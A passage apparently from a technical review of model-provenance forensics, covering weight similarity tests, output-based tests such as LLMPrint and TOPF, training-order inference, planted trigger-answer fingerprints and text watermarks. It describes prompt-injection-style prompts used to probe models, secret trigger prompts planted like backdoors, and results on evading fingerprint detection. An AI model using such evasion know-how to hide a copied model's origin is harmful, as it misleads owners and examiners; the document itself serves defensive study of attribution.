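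Thakur and Khoury likewise note, in calibrating their own test, that the effective sample size depends on the number of independently trained models, not the number of pairs. The most cautious count of AWM's evidence uses only pairs with no model in common, and 20 models give ten such pairs. Zero errors in ten pairs would be consistent with a false positive rate of up to 26%. The evidence is probably equivalent to more than ten independent pairs but fewer than 90, so the upper limit on the false positive rate is probably between 3.3% and 26%.

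AWM detected all 60 derived pairs, which is consistent with a true positive rate as low as 95%. The likelihood ratio of a match is therefore at least about 29 on the generous count (0.95 / 0.033) and at least about 4 on the cautious one (0.95 / 0.26). The real ratios may be far higher, but this test cannot show that.

These limits apply to a bare "match" at the threshold, and the score is more informative. An unrelated suspect could score 99% only if it were more than sixty times as similar as the closest unrelated pair in the test. There is also good reason to think this almost never happens, because separate random starts give unrelated weights. A score of 4% is much harder to interpret because the answer depends on the threshold. A report of an AWM comparison should therefore print the score next to those of unrelated models, as Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does.

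Thakur and Khoury compare the reference model with n models that other teams trained independently, and declare a match only if the suspect scores higher than all of them. If the suspect was also trained independently, the chance of a false match is 1/(n + 1). For Llama 2 they found seven suitable models, so the chance is one in eight. Reducing it to 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same shape, and probably no model family has that many.

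The unrelated models used to test AWM also came from different developers or, in a few cases, from different generations of one developer's models. An examiner may need to know how AWM scores separately trained models from the same series. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested AWM, HuRef and the attention-variance method on their own model pairs. All three methods gave every listed pair of a base model and its further-trained version a near-perfect score, from 0.997 to 1.000. AWM scored separately trained models of different sizes from one series, such as two Qwen2.5 models, about as low as models from different companies.

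Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want a test that also detects models that share a recipe but no weights. It is an advantage when the accusation is copying, because neither model's weights were copied from the other. Such pairs did reduce the detection rate of Ritch's weight test.

The near-perfect scores cannot distinguish between versions of the same base model. Chen and colleagues address this by measuring how far the main directions in the weight matrices have rotated during further training. Llama 3.1 scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a small dataset, 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's own instruction-following version. A measure like this might help an examiner work out which version a suspect started from, but Chen and colleagues did not test it for that purpose.

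### Refusal directions, attention differences and residual signatures

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) compare two models using the effects of training them to refuse harmful requests. They run each model on harmful and harmless prompts, average its activations for each group at each layer, and subtract one average from the other. They average these differences over the middle layers to get a direction they call a refusal vector, then compute the cosine between the two models' vectors.

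The method matched all 76 derived models in the test to the correct base family out of six. Eight separately trained models had an average similarity below 0.01 to one another. But the correct family was always an option in the 76-model test, so the test did not measure how often the method would assign a family to a model that belonged to none of them.

The score also depends on how a model was changed. Compressed copies scored at least 0.97 against their base models, and merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79. Models whose safety training had been undone scored about 0.5. A pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family, slightly above the threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest.

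Their paper also lists a model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against the other unpruned members of the Llama family. These scores are not evidence that the method detects distillation, because DeepSeek started from Llama's weights and trained them further on the answers of its own R1 model.

AttnDiff, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, measures how a model's attention shifts when one word reverses the meaning of a sentence, such as "never" becoming "always" in a statement about parallel lines. They used 60 such sentence pairs, reduced the change in each part of the model's attention to three numbers, and compared models with CKA. The method's AUC was 0.988 on 36 related and 33 unrelated models, almost the same as REEF's on those models.

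The paper's abstract reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones, but the two groups were less clearly separated in its larger test. At a threshold of 0.25, the method flagged all 36 related models and eight unrelated ones, so 81.8% of the flagged models were related and the false positive rate was about 24%. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the reported figures imply that the method missed eight of the 36 related models at that threshold.

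Thakur and Khoury's residual signatures use weights alone, like AWM. Each layer of a model contains a block that takes in a list of d numbers, expands it, and shrinks it back to d numbers, which the model adds to the original list. Multiplying the matrix that shrinks the list by the one that expands it gives a square matrix M, in which the order of the hidden units cancels out. They split it into two parts:

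M = (tr(M) / d) × I + E

where I is the identity matrix. Training tends to produce a large first part in any model of this design, so it says nothing about descent. E differs from one training run to the next, and the method compares it between two models by cosine similarity, layer by layer.

The researchers tested the method on small language models of about 30 million weights, which they trained themselves so that they knew how the models were related. Pruned models scored 0.937 on average when compared with their originals, and the lowest score was 0.855. Fine-tuned or compressed models scored higher. No unrelated model scored above 0.004.

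On public models, the scores against Llama 2 were 0.995 for Meta's chat version, 0.996 for Vicuna (a well-known fine-tuned version) and 0.336 for CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on code. Seven separately trained models with the same shape scored at most 0.0004. The paper's text gives a lower maximum, but one entry in its table is higher. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is wide, but the test was very small, with only three related and seven unrelated models.

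### Where the comparison stops

Each method can compare only certain kinds of models. Residual signatures work only if the two models have the same number of layers and the same width, so they could not have linked Llama-3.2-1B to the larger model it came from. HuRef also requires the same number of layers. AWM does not, but the models must share some vocabulary. AWM's test also relies heavily on one model family, since half of the 60 derived models come from a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

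Thakur and Khoury's score, like Ritch's, does not show which model came first. Liu and colleagues write that conclusions from this kind of comparison are probabilistic, and that a planted mark with a secret key can give firmer proof of ownership.

None of these methods works with only a model's outputs. If the suspect model runs behind a paid service, its owner would have to hand over the weights, or a court or regulator would have to obtain them.

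Thakur and Khoury's test also confirmed that distillation leaves no trace in the weights. Small models trained on another model's outputs agreed with it on the next word 1.4 percentage points more often. But they had started from their own random weights, and their final weights scored 0.002 against that model's, compared with 0.003 for models that had not been trained on its outputs.

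## Testing a model through its outputs alone

When a suspect model runs behind a paid service, an examiner can see only its outputs. The complainant can still hand over its own model, and the examiner can download open models for comparison. The examiner then tests whether the suspect's answers are more like those of the complainant's model than an unrelated model's answers would be. Some of these tests detect most derived models in their developers' own trials, but their false positive rates depend heavily on which unrelated models the developers chose.

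The service usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time.

### Counting agreements

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, devised a test that needs only the text of the replies. Its prompts are unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". An opening like "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model completes it the same way. The examiner sends the same prompts to the suspect and to its possible parent, and compares only the next token each produces. The agreement rate is

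μ = prompts with the same next token / all prompts

Unrelated models also often agree. Among the small base models in the study, two models gave the same next token on about 33% of prompts on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. No fixed agreement rate can therefore count as proof, so the examiner also measures how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models, which have similar abilities but cannot be its ancestors.

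A z-test then compares the two agreement rates for each control model. In its usual form, with T prompts, it computes

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

where μᵢ is the suspect's agreement with control model i and p is the average of the two rates. From z the examiner gets a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 43% of prompts and with a control on 40%. With 500 prompts the p-value is about 0.17, so the gap could easily be luck. With 3,000 prompts it is about 0.009.

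The more comparisons the examiner runs, the more likely one is to pass by chance, so the examiner applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next smallest at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The examiner reports a derivation only if every comparison passes. If nobody has named a parent, the examiner treats the model that agrees most with the suspect as the candidate parent and compares it with all the others.

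### What the agreement test detects

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. One benchmark contained 100 models derived from ten well-known base models. The other contained 383 models derived from 57 smaller base models, plus 148 with no known parent. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the derivations the test reported were correct (precision), and it detected 80 to 90% of the actual derivations (recall).

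| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts made the test more sensitive but less precise, because with enough prompts it picks up real but slight resemblances between models that have no common ancestor. The p-value accounts only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for the possibility that two separate teams trained similar models, so the 5% significance level is not a 5% risk of a false accusation.

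Precision is also a poor guide to that risk, because it depends on how many of the suspect models really have a parent. At 2,000 prompts on the smaller models, the figures imply about 295 correct reports and 26 wrong ones. If all 26 were about the 148 models without a known parent, the false positive rate would be about 17%. The true rate is probably lower, since some wrong reports may name the wrong parent for a model that does have one.

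The choice of controls matters at least as much. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which include specialised medical and coding models. Coding models naturally agree more with each other than with general models, so an examiner testing one needs other coding models among the controls.

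Precision was close to 100% when the examiner tested for one particular parent model. However, the researchers picked the wrong parents in that trial at random. A real complainant usually suspects a model because it already resembles the complainant's own, which makes the test harder.

Similar training data can defeat this approach. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) mainly covers p-values computed from weights, but it also measures how far Llama 2's next-word probabilities are from those of other models. Llama 2's probabilities were closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of any of the four listed models derived from Llama 2.

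### Searching for telling prompts

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which replaces ordinary prompts with ones tailored to a base model. Prompt injection means writing input that overrides a model's normal behaviour. LLMPrint uses it to draw out slight preferences the model already has, so the fingerprint does not have to be planted.

Each prompt tells the model to output a random word and ends with a string of tokens. A search program adjusts this string to make the base model slightly prefer one of two related words, such as "cat" over "dog". A slight preference is better because an unrelated model is less likely to share it reliably. The preferred word should also be more probable than all other words combined, excluding its rival, so that further training does not easily make a third word the most probable.

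The examiner repeats this for 300 word pairs and records which word in each pair the suspect model is more likely to output. If the service returns probabilities, one query per prompt is enough. Otherwise the examiner sends each prompt 100 times and counts the answers, which takes 30,000 queries. The suspect model counts as derived if enough of its results match the base model's. Hu and colleagues set that threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average for 13 unrelated models.

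They tested five base models, with 463 further-trained and 230 compressed versions. The table gives the true positive rates.

| Base model | Further-trained, answers only | Further-trained, with probabilities | Compressed, answers only | Compressed, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 89.3% | 90.3% | 98.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.8% | 95.8% | 81.2% | 95.7% |
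| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen1.5B | 96.1% | 95.1% | 88.9% | 95.2% |
| SmoLLM2-135M | 86.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5% in these trials. The method also detected 64 of 70 models that other people had made by merging Llama-3-8B with another model.

The low false positive rate is less well supported than it would seem from the number of models tested, because the unrelated suspects for each base model were versions of the other four. Hundreds of negative results therefore come from only four families. The false positive rate again rose with more queries, reaching 9.3% when Hu and colleagues doubled the repetitions to 200 per prompt on Llama-3-8B.

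They attribute the misses to damage to the suspect models. The Mistral versions that the test missed had lost an average of about 20 percentage points on at least one standard benchmark. This explanation is less convincing for the DeepSeek versions, which had lost only five or six points.

Hu and colleagues also tested deliberate evasion, using versions of Llama-3-8B that LLMPrint had previously detected. LLMPrint detected none of them when the evader knew the prompts and word pairs, 16.7% when the evader knew the method and its settings but not the word pairs, and 96.7% when the evader had only a general idea of the method.

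A complainant who discloses the prompts in a dispute should therefore assume that later suspects can defeat them. Keeping the word pairs secret offers limited protection, because Hu and colleagues have published their method and code. However, they think their middle case gives the evader more advantages than a real evader would have.

### LeaFBench as a common yardstick

Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models. Shao and colleagues built LeaFBench to compare methods on the same set of models. It contains 149 model instances based on seven pre-trained models, with 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications change the weights, such as further training, merging and compression. Others do not, such as system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), document retrieval and different random sampling settings. Comparing each instance with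 13 possible source models gives 1,937 pairs.

In one study, four output tests did badly at identifying derived models. TRAP searches for prompts that make the source model give a chosen answer, and LLMmap trains a network to recognise models by their replies to selected questions. Model Equality Testing checks statistically whether two sets of replies could come from the same model, and a simple baseline compares numerical summaries of the text. The four tests' AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, while the best two weight tests exceeded 0.99. At a 1% false positive rate, the output tests detected between 23% and 36% of derived models.

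A match is informative even in the weakest of these results. For Model Equality Testing, which had the highest detection rate, a match has a likelihood ratio of about 36. If one suspect in ten is a copy, a match raises the probability that a given suspect is one to 80%. A failure to match has a likelihood ratio of about 0.65, so it does little to clear a suspect.

The much better accuracy figures, 82 to 89%, are misleading. The benchmark has seven model families, so roughly six pairs in seven are unrelated, and a test that never reported a match would be about 86% accurate.

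Output tests worked better when the source model had already been trained to follow instructions. TRAP's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.89 for such models, but between 0.50 and 0.71 for models with only pre-training, whose replies vary more. The tests also did much worse when the suspect model had been trained further, with AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.62 across the four tests.

Shao and colleagues did not include LLMPrint or the agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues among their eight methods, so the high detection rates for those two come only from their developers' own collections.

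### Scoring the suspect's replies with the owner's model

In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) extract more information from plain text by running it through the owner's model. Their method, TOPF, relies on the observation that sampled replies vary while the probabilities behind them stay fairly stable.

The examiner collects about 20 replies from the suspect, feeds them to the source model and three unrelated reference models, and records the probability that each model assigns to every token. If the suspect derives from the source, the source should assign high probabilities to tokens in much the same places in the suspect's replies as in its own. A small neural network, trained on replies from the source and reference models, turns these sequences of probabilities into a list of numbers. The score is high only if the suspect's numbers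 are close to the source's, and closer to them than to the reference models'.

At a 3% false positive rate, TOPF detected 93% of the models derived from a DeepSeek reasoning model, 89% of those derived from Qwen3-8B and 90% of those derived from GPT-OSS-20B. Among ordinary chat models, it detected all those derived from Qwen2.5-7B and 87% of those from Mistral-7B, but only 54% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 74% for TRAP. With three replies instead of 20, TOPF's detection rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 89% to 69%.

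These figures cannot be compared with LeaFBench's, because Yang and colleagues used their own set of suspect models and allowed more false positives. TRAP detected 51 to 74% of derived models in Yang and colleagues' trial and 23% in LeaFBench. Hu and colleagues found that TRAP flagged half of the unrelated further-trained models. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a TOPF result as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof".

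### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a way to calculate the exact risk of a false match. They criticise tests of output similarity because models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. They instead test for a feature that similar data cannot produce.

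A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early in its training. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and an independently trained model should not reflect it. The examiner takes a random sample of passages from the owner's training data and obtains the probability that the suspect model assigns to each. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the examiner divides each probability by the one that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same passage. The test then measures the rank correlation ρ between these ratios and the passages' positions in the owner's training run.

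With n passages, the correlation converts to a p-value through

t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives t = 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is not statistically significant. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives t = 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²³.

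Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose developers published their training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six models. Three of the weakest results came from small Pythia models that had become much worse at predicting text. The test also showed that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, was almost certainly trained on a different version of its dataset from the one named in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

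Here the p-value bounds the risk of a false match, provided the owner really shuffled the data. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, testing all the text-generation models that Ritch counted on Hugging Face would flag an expected 0.004 unrelated models, compared with about 4,400 at a 1% false positive rate.

A low p-value shows only that the suspect model is not independent of the owner's training run. In principle, distillation could also create such a dependence.

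The test needs many queries if the model has since been trained much further. For an OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed 256 million tokens of queries to get a p-value below 10⁻⁴. The larger obstacle is that the owner must know the training order and be willing to reveal it. Many developers keep their data private for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can check the result.

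They also tried to identify a model from its text alone, as one might with a suspected social media bot. One test needed several hundred thousand tokens, even when nobody had modified the model. Another needed only a few hundred, but the owner had to retrain copies of the model on reshuffled data. In small-scale trials, this second test failed once the suspect model had been trained further on 1% as much text as the original run used.

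### What the service returns and what stands around the model

| Test | What the service must return | What else the examiner needs | Amount of querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Next token | Query access to the possible parent and control models | 500 to 3,000 prompts |
| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Next token, or its probabilities | Weights of the base model | 30,000 queries, or 300 with probabilities |
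| TOPF (Yang and colleagues) | Full text replies | Weights of the source and reference models | About 20 replies |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Word probabilities, or replies from which to estimate them | Training data in order | 100,000 to 5 million tokens in the main trials |

The probabilities of a model's likeliest next tokens are often enough to identify its source. When Hu and colleagues limited LLMPrint to the 20 likeliest tokens, which is all that some commercial services provide, its detection rate for further-trained versions of Llama did not change. Its detection rate for compressed versions fell from 87.5% to 83.3%, a difference of one model out of 24.

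The software around a model can also make an exact copy answer differently from the original. A model's next word depends on all the text before it, and the suspect model may receive an operator's system prompt and retrieved documents along with the examiner's question. Tests that rely on a single next token seem especially vulnerable to this added text. The trials of LLMPrint and the agreement test concentrated instead on models whose weights had changed.

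In LeaFBench, system prompts and document retrieval weakened fingerprinting less than further training did. TRAP's AUC fell from 0.76 for instruction-following models to 0.70 when the service also retrieved documents, and barely changed when a prompt gave the model a role to play. Yang and colleagues also found that system prompts and retrieval lowered TOPF's scores less than further training or merging did.

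A service may also combine several models. Shao and colleagues point out that the other models' replies can then dilute the suspect's traits, and that a match would not show which model is the copy. The operator may switch models between queries, so the examiner should record when each reply arrived and repeat the test on another day.

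## Marks planted in a model before release

Tests that compare models' existing traits are less reliable when unrelated models share those traits. Before release, a developer can plant a mark that unrelated models would not be expected to carry. The mark can be placed in the weights, in trained answers to secret questions, or in the statistics of the text the model writes. In each case the owner keeps a secret key, and the evidence is that the suspect model matches the key more often than chance would explain.

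### Marks in the weights

To mark the weights, the owner might use the key to choose 64 weighted sums of the numbers in one matrix and assign each a sign, plus or minus. During training, a small penalty pushes every sum towards its assigned sign. Anyone with the key and access to the weights can later recompute the sums and count how many signs agree. In an unrelated model, each sign should match about half the time, so the probability that all 64 agree is 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. The argument is the same as for odd and even rows in a chip layout, and it also assumes that the owner fixed the key in advance.

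An examiner who can read both models' weights can usually compare them directly, as AWM does, without any mark. A weight mark is more useful when the owner has handed out several copies of one model, because a direct comparison would score those copies as nearly identical.

### Secret questions and answers

Testing a model with planted questions requires access only to its outputs. The owner trains the model to give set answers to certain questions and later asks the suspect service those questions. The answers are hard to choose because training a model to give thousands of absurd answers damages it, but other models may also give an ordinary answer.

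Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers that are sensible but uncommon. A model would normally answer "German" when asked for the official language of Germany, so the owner might plant "Deutsch". Their software ranks the model's possible next tokens by probability, skips the most likely ones, which together make up 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three. Before it was trained to give the chosen answers, the model assigned them an average probability of 1.4%.

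The random pick also limits the false positive rate. The owner's secret draw was equally likely to land on any of the three candidates, so an unrelated model can match on at most a third of the questions on average, whatever its preferences. If the owner plants M questions with k candidate answers each, and claims ownership when more than m answers match, then

false positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

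With 10 questions, three candidate answers each, and a claim made only when more than six answers match, the upper bound on the rate of false claims is 24%, which is too high to be useful. With 100 questions and a claim made only above 60 matches, the bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The real rate is probably much lower, since the planted answers were unlikely to begin with.

An owner also needs many questions because using one in a dispute may make it public, and operators can then block it. Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 question-answer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, without a significant drop in its benchmark score. Earlier schemes had planted about 100. To preserve the model's performance, they repeatedly averaged its weights with the original model's during training and mixed text written by the original into the training data.

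To measure whether the marks persist, the researchers trained the marked model further on a public set of instructions and asked the questions again. The table shows the results for 1,024 pairs. The safeguards are the averaging and the mixed-in text.

| Planted answers | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
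| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The safeguards improve the model but make the marks easier to forget. With 8,192 pairs, a little over 60% survived, a smaller share than with 1,024 pairs, but the number of surviving pairs rose from about 790 to more than 4,900.

### Marks in the statistics of text

In the best-known text watermark, the key and the last few tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model writes each token. The software then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, give the standard test statistic:

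z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

Here L is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what unmarked text would be expected to contain, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green count in unmarked text.

Suppose γ is 0.25 and the passage has 200 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 50 green ones. If 80 are green, then

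z = (80 − 50) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × 200) = 30 / 6.12 = 4.9

A common threshold for z is 4, which gives about three false positives in 100,000 passages. Unmarked text would reach 80 green tokens roughly twice in a million passages. A 50-token passage with the same share of green tokens would have a z of only 2.4, too low for the examiner to call it marked.

Other schemes leave each token's probability unchanged when averaged over many keys. In one, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, which looks random to anyone without the key. It then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in the text. This sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

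These marks are weak when the model has little choice of words. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the detector for Meta's *TextSeal* watermark on 6,000 answers in five languages. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, excluding the model's reasoning, and the detector recognised 63.3% of them at a 0.1% false positive rate.

### Different marks for different customers

An owner who gives the weights to several customers can plant a different set of question-and-answer pairs in each copy, much as Qu and Potkonjak proposed for chip designs. If the owner finds an unauthorized copy, the planted answers it gives show which customer's copy it was.

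Giving every customer separate question-and-answer pairs would make the marks vulnerable to customers who cooperate, so Nasery and colleagues let copies share pairs, putting each pair into each copy at random with probability p. To identify a leaked copy, the owner asks it all M questions and, each time it gives the planted answer, adds a point to every customer's copy that contains that pair. The copy with the most points is the likely source.

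With 2,048 pairs and p = 0.243, each copy holds about 498 pairs. The leaked copy would score about 498 if all its pairs survived. Any other copy would score about 2,048 × 0.243² = 121, with a standard deviation of about 11. If only 60% survived, the scores would be about 299 and 73, which are still easy to tell apart.

In the team's trials with 2,048 copies, the method almost always identified at least one of three cooperating customers when there were more than about 2,000 pairs. It may not identify all three, and the number of pairs needed rises steeply as more customers cooperate. As with chips, a match identifies the copy but not who passed it on.

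### What survives further training and merging

In January 2026, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DNF*, compared three kinds of planted response in Mistral-7B:

- IF uses prompts made of improbable text, all with the same fixed answer.
- HashChain uses natural questions, and a scrambling function picks the answer to each.
- DNF, the team's own scheme, uses prompts that combine a set style, such as computer code or Shakespearean English, with a hidden cue such as a particular variable name.

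The team then trained the marked models further on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or UltraChat, two public datasets. The table shows the share of trigger prompts that still produced the planted response.

| Model tested | IF | HashChain | DNF, code | DNF, Shakespearean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on Dolly | 100% | 0% | 34% | 76% |
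| After training on UltraChat | 100% | 0% | 98% | 89% |

HashChain's collapse fits Nasery and colleagues' finding that models easily forget ordinary questions with random answers. Both teams suspect that unusual prompts last longer because they have little to do with the model's normal behaviour, so later training hardly affects them. But they are also easier for an operator to notice. Xu and colleagues measured each prompt's perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. The average was 410 for IF, 38 for HashChain and 13 for DNF's code prompts.

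Even after the share of trigger prompts that produce DNF's planted response falls from 100% to 34%, a suspect model's matches would still be very hard to explain as coincidence. None of the unrelated models that Xu and colleagues tried gave the response, and only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it by accident. The same 34% would prove nothing under Nasery and colleagues' bound, which allows an unrelated model to match a third of the time.

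Merging weakened the marks more. Xu and colleagues blended the marked Mistral model with an unmarked one in different proportions, using two standard merging methods. With the first method, DNF's Shakespearean mark still responded 97% of the time when the marked model made up half of the blend, 66% at a 40% share, and never at 30%. With the second, it responded 59% of the time at a 30% share and 22% at 20%. HashChain had largely vanished once the marked model's share fell to 50% with the first method and 60% with the second, while IF survived much better.

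The ranking should be treated with some caution because the team was testing its own scheme against competitors. The tests also used ordinary changes to a model, which are easier for a mark to survive than deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Text marks trained into the weights

The software that picks each token normally adds the watermark to a model's text, so the watermark disappears when someone runs the weights with other software. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model can learn to write watermarked text without such software by training on the output of a watermarked teacher model. The model lost this ability when it was trained further on normal text.

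Hwang and colleagues reexamined a more recent version, in which the owner trains the model to write marked text in only one domain, such as French. To check a suspect model, the owner collects its answers to 1,000 French prompts and tests them together. The researchers reported in October 2026 that the usual evaluation had understated the damage the mark did to the model. Accuracy on a French benchmark fell only from 64% to 61%, but when the model continued French writing prompts, the perplexity of its text rose from 4.6 to 28.3 and an AI judge's quality score fell from 7.8 to 3.7 out of 10.

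A mark with half the boost to green tokens still more than doubled the perplexity of the original model's text, and halving the boost again made the mark undetectable after some changes to the model.

They argue that the teacher's watermark was denser than the task needed. A watermark for checking single texts has to be dense, but an owner checking a model can combine faint evidence from many answers. Their teacher therefore boosts a green token only if the original model scores it almost as highly as its top choice. In two of their better settings, perplexity was 2% and 4% above the original's. In the best settings, the mark's detection score stayed above the threshold of 4 even after compression, pruning, changed instructions or further training on French conversations.

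In these experiments, the owner trains the mark into its own model. Whether a mark can also pass into a competitor's model without the competitor's knowledge is a separate question.

### Radioactivity

Weight marks do not survive distillation, and planted pairs are unlikely to survive it because the competitor would have to ask the secret questions. A text watermark is the main kind of mark that could survive, because it runs through all the text the competitor collects. Researchers call marked text radioactive if a model trained on it picks up a detectable trace.

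In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues used Llama-2-chat to generate 100,000 instructions with answers, all marked with the green-list watermark. They then trained an older model, the original Llama, on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% marked text.

One test, which required access to the weights, was to feed other marked text from Llama-2 into the trained model and check whether its predictions for the next token leaned towards the green lists. The other, which required only access to outputs, was to ask the model questions and score only tokens that followed word sequences common in Llama-2's marked text. Neither test required knowing what the model had trained on. The first gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when 5% of the training text was marked, and the second did so at 10%. If the owner had kept the exact text that the other developer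 collected, 1% was enough for either test.

An early version of the output test falsely indicated that a model had trained on marked text, with an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The questions themselves contained marked text, and the model's answers repeated parts of it. After the team stopped scoring repeated sequences and those already in the question, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for a model that had never trained on marked text.

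The trace weakens with further training but does not quickly disappear. When 10% of the training text was marked, a second round of training on human-written text raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a test with access to the model's weights. The trace is also weaker when the watermark has a longer window, meaning that its key uses more of the preceding tokens. In a test with access to the model's outputs, after training on fully marked text, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a window of one token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Longer sequences recur less often in training, so the model learns less from each.

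Later work extended this to the kind of distillation that worries developers. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematical reasoning written by one with 14 billion. Three watermarks that leave token probabilities unchanged all passed to the smaller model, including SynthID, which Google uses in Gemini. But the detection test needed access to the smaller model's predictions and used its training text, which an outside examiner would rarely have.

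Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, needed only the suspect's answers. The examiner takes a small unmarked model and calculates how its weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. The examiner repeats the calculation for text that the original model wrote under its real key, and for text written under many decoy keys that nobody has used in public. After subtracting the changes that any model would need for the same task, the examiner ranks the keys by how closely their changes point in the suspect's direction. The p-value is

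p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (number of decoys + 1)

With 999 decoys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which occurs when the real key ranks first. If the suspect model has no connection with the key, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so the false positive rate does not depend on which unrelated models are chosen for comparison.

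The team tested 1,200 models distilled from a 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model on mathematics. The table gives the detection rates at a 0.1% false positive rate.

| Window of the watermark | New test | 2024 output test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

For the three-token window, a match has a likelihood ratio of 450 with the new test and 13 with the old one. If one suspect in a hundred was distilled from the owner's model, about 82% of matches would be correct with the new test and 12% with the old. The new test also worked after compression, pruning and reinforcement learning. Further training on unmarked text can weaken the trace in the answers, though Chang and colleagues report that the trace remains easy to find in the weights.

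A mark may even pass between models without any text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a model could pick up a mark from the scores another model gave its answers, and that the mark was still detectable after further training.

Most of this evidence comes from overlapping teams at Meta, using models that they distilled themselves. A match would also not show how the marked text got into the training data. Sander and colleagues noted in 2024 that people hired to write training examples sometimes have a chatbot write them, so a developer may unintentionally train on another company's outputs.

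### Timing and use by developers

An owner has to plant a mark before releasing a model, so copies that have already leaked stay unmarked. Similarly, a model distilled from unmarked text has no watermark to inherit, even if the developer starts marking its text later.

Developers have recently begun to mark text on a large scale, mainly to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026), future Claude models will use a version of SynthID-Text. The company also plans to add watermarks to older models. In July it signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, along with about 190 others. Mistral published its own watermark on 2 December 2026, and its *Keyrings and TextOrca* reports detection rates of 91 to 95% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

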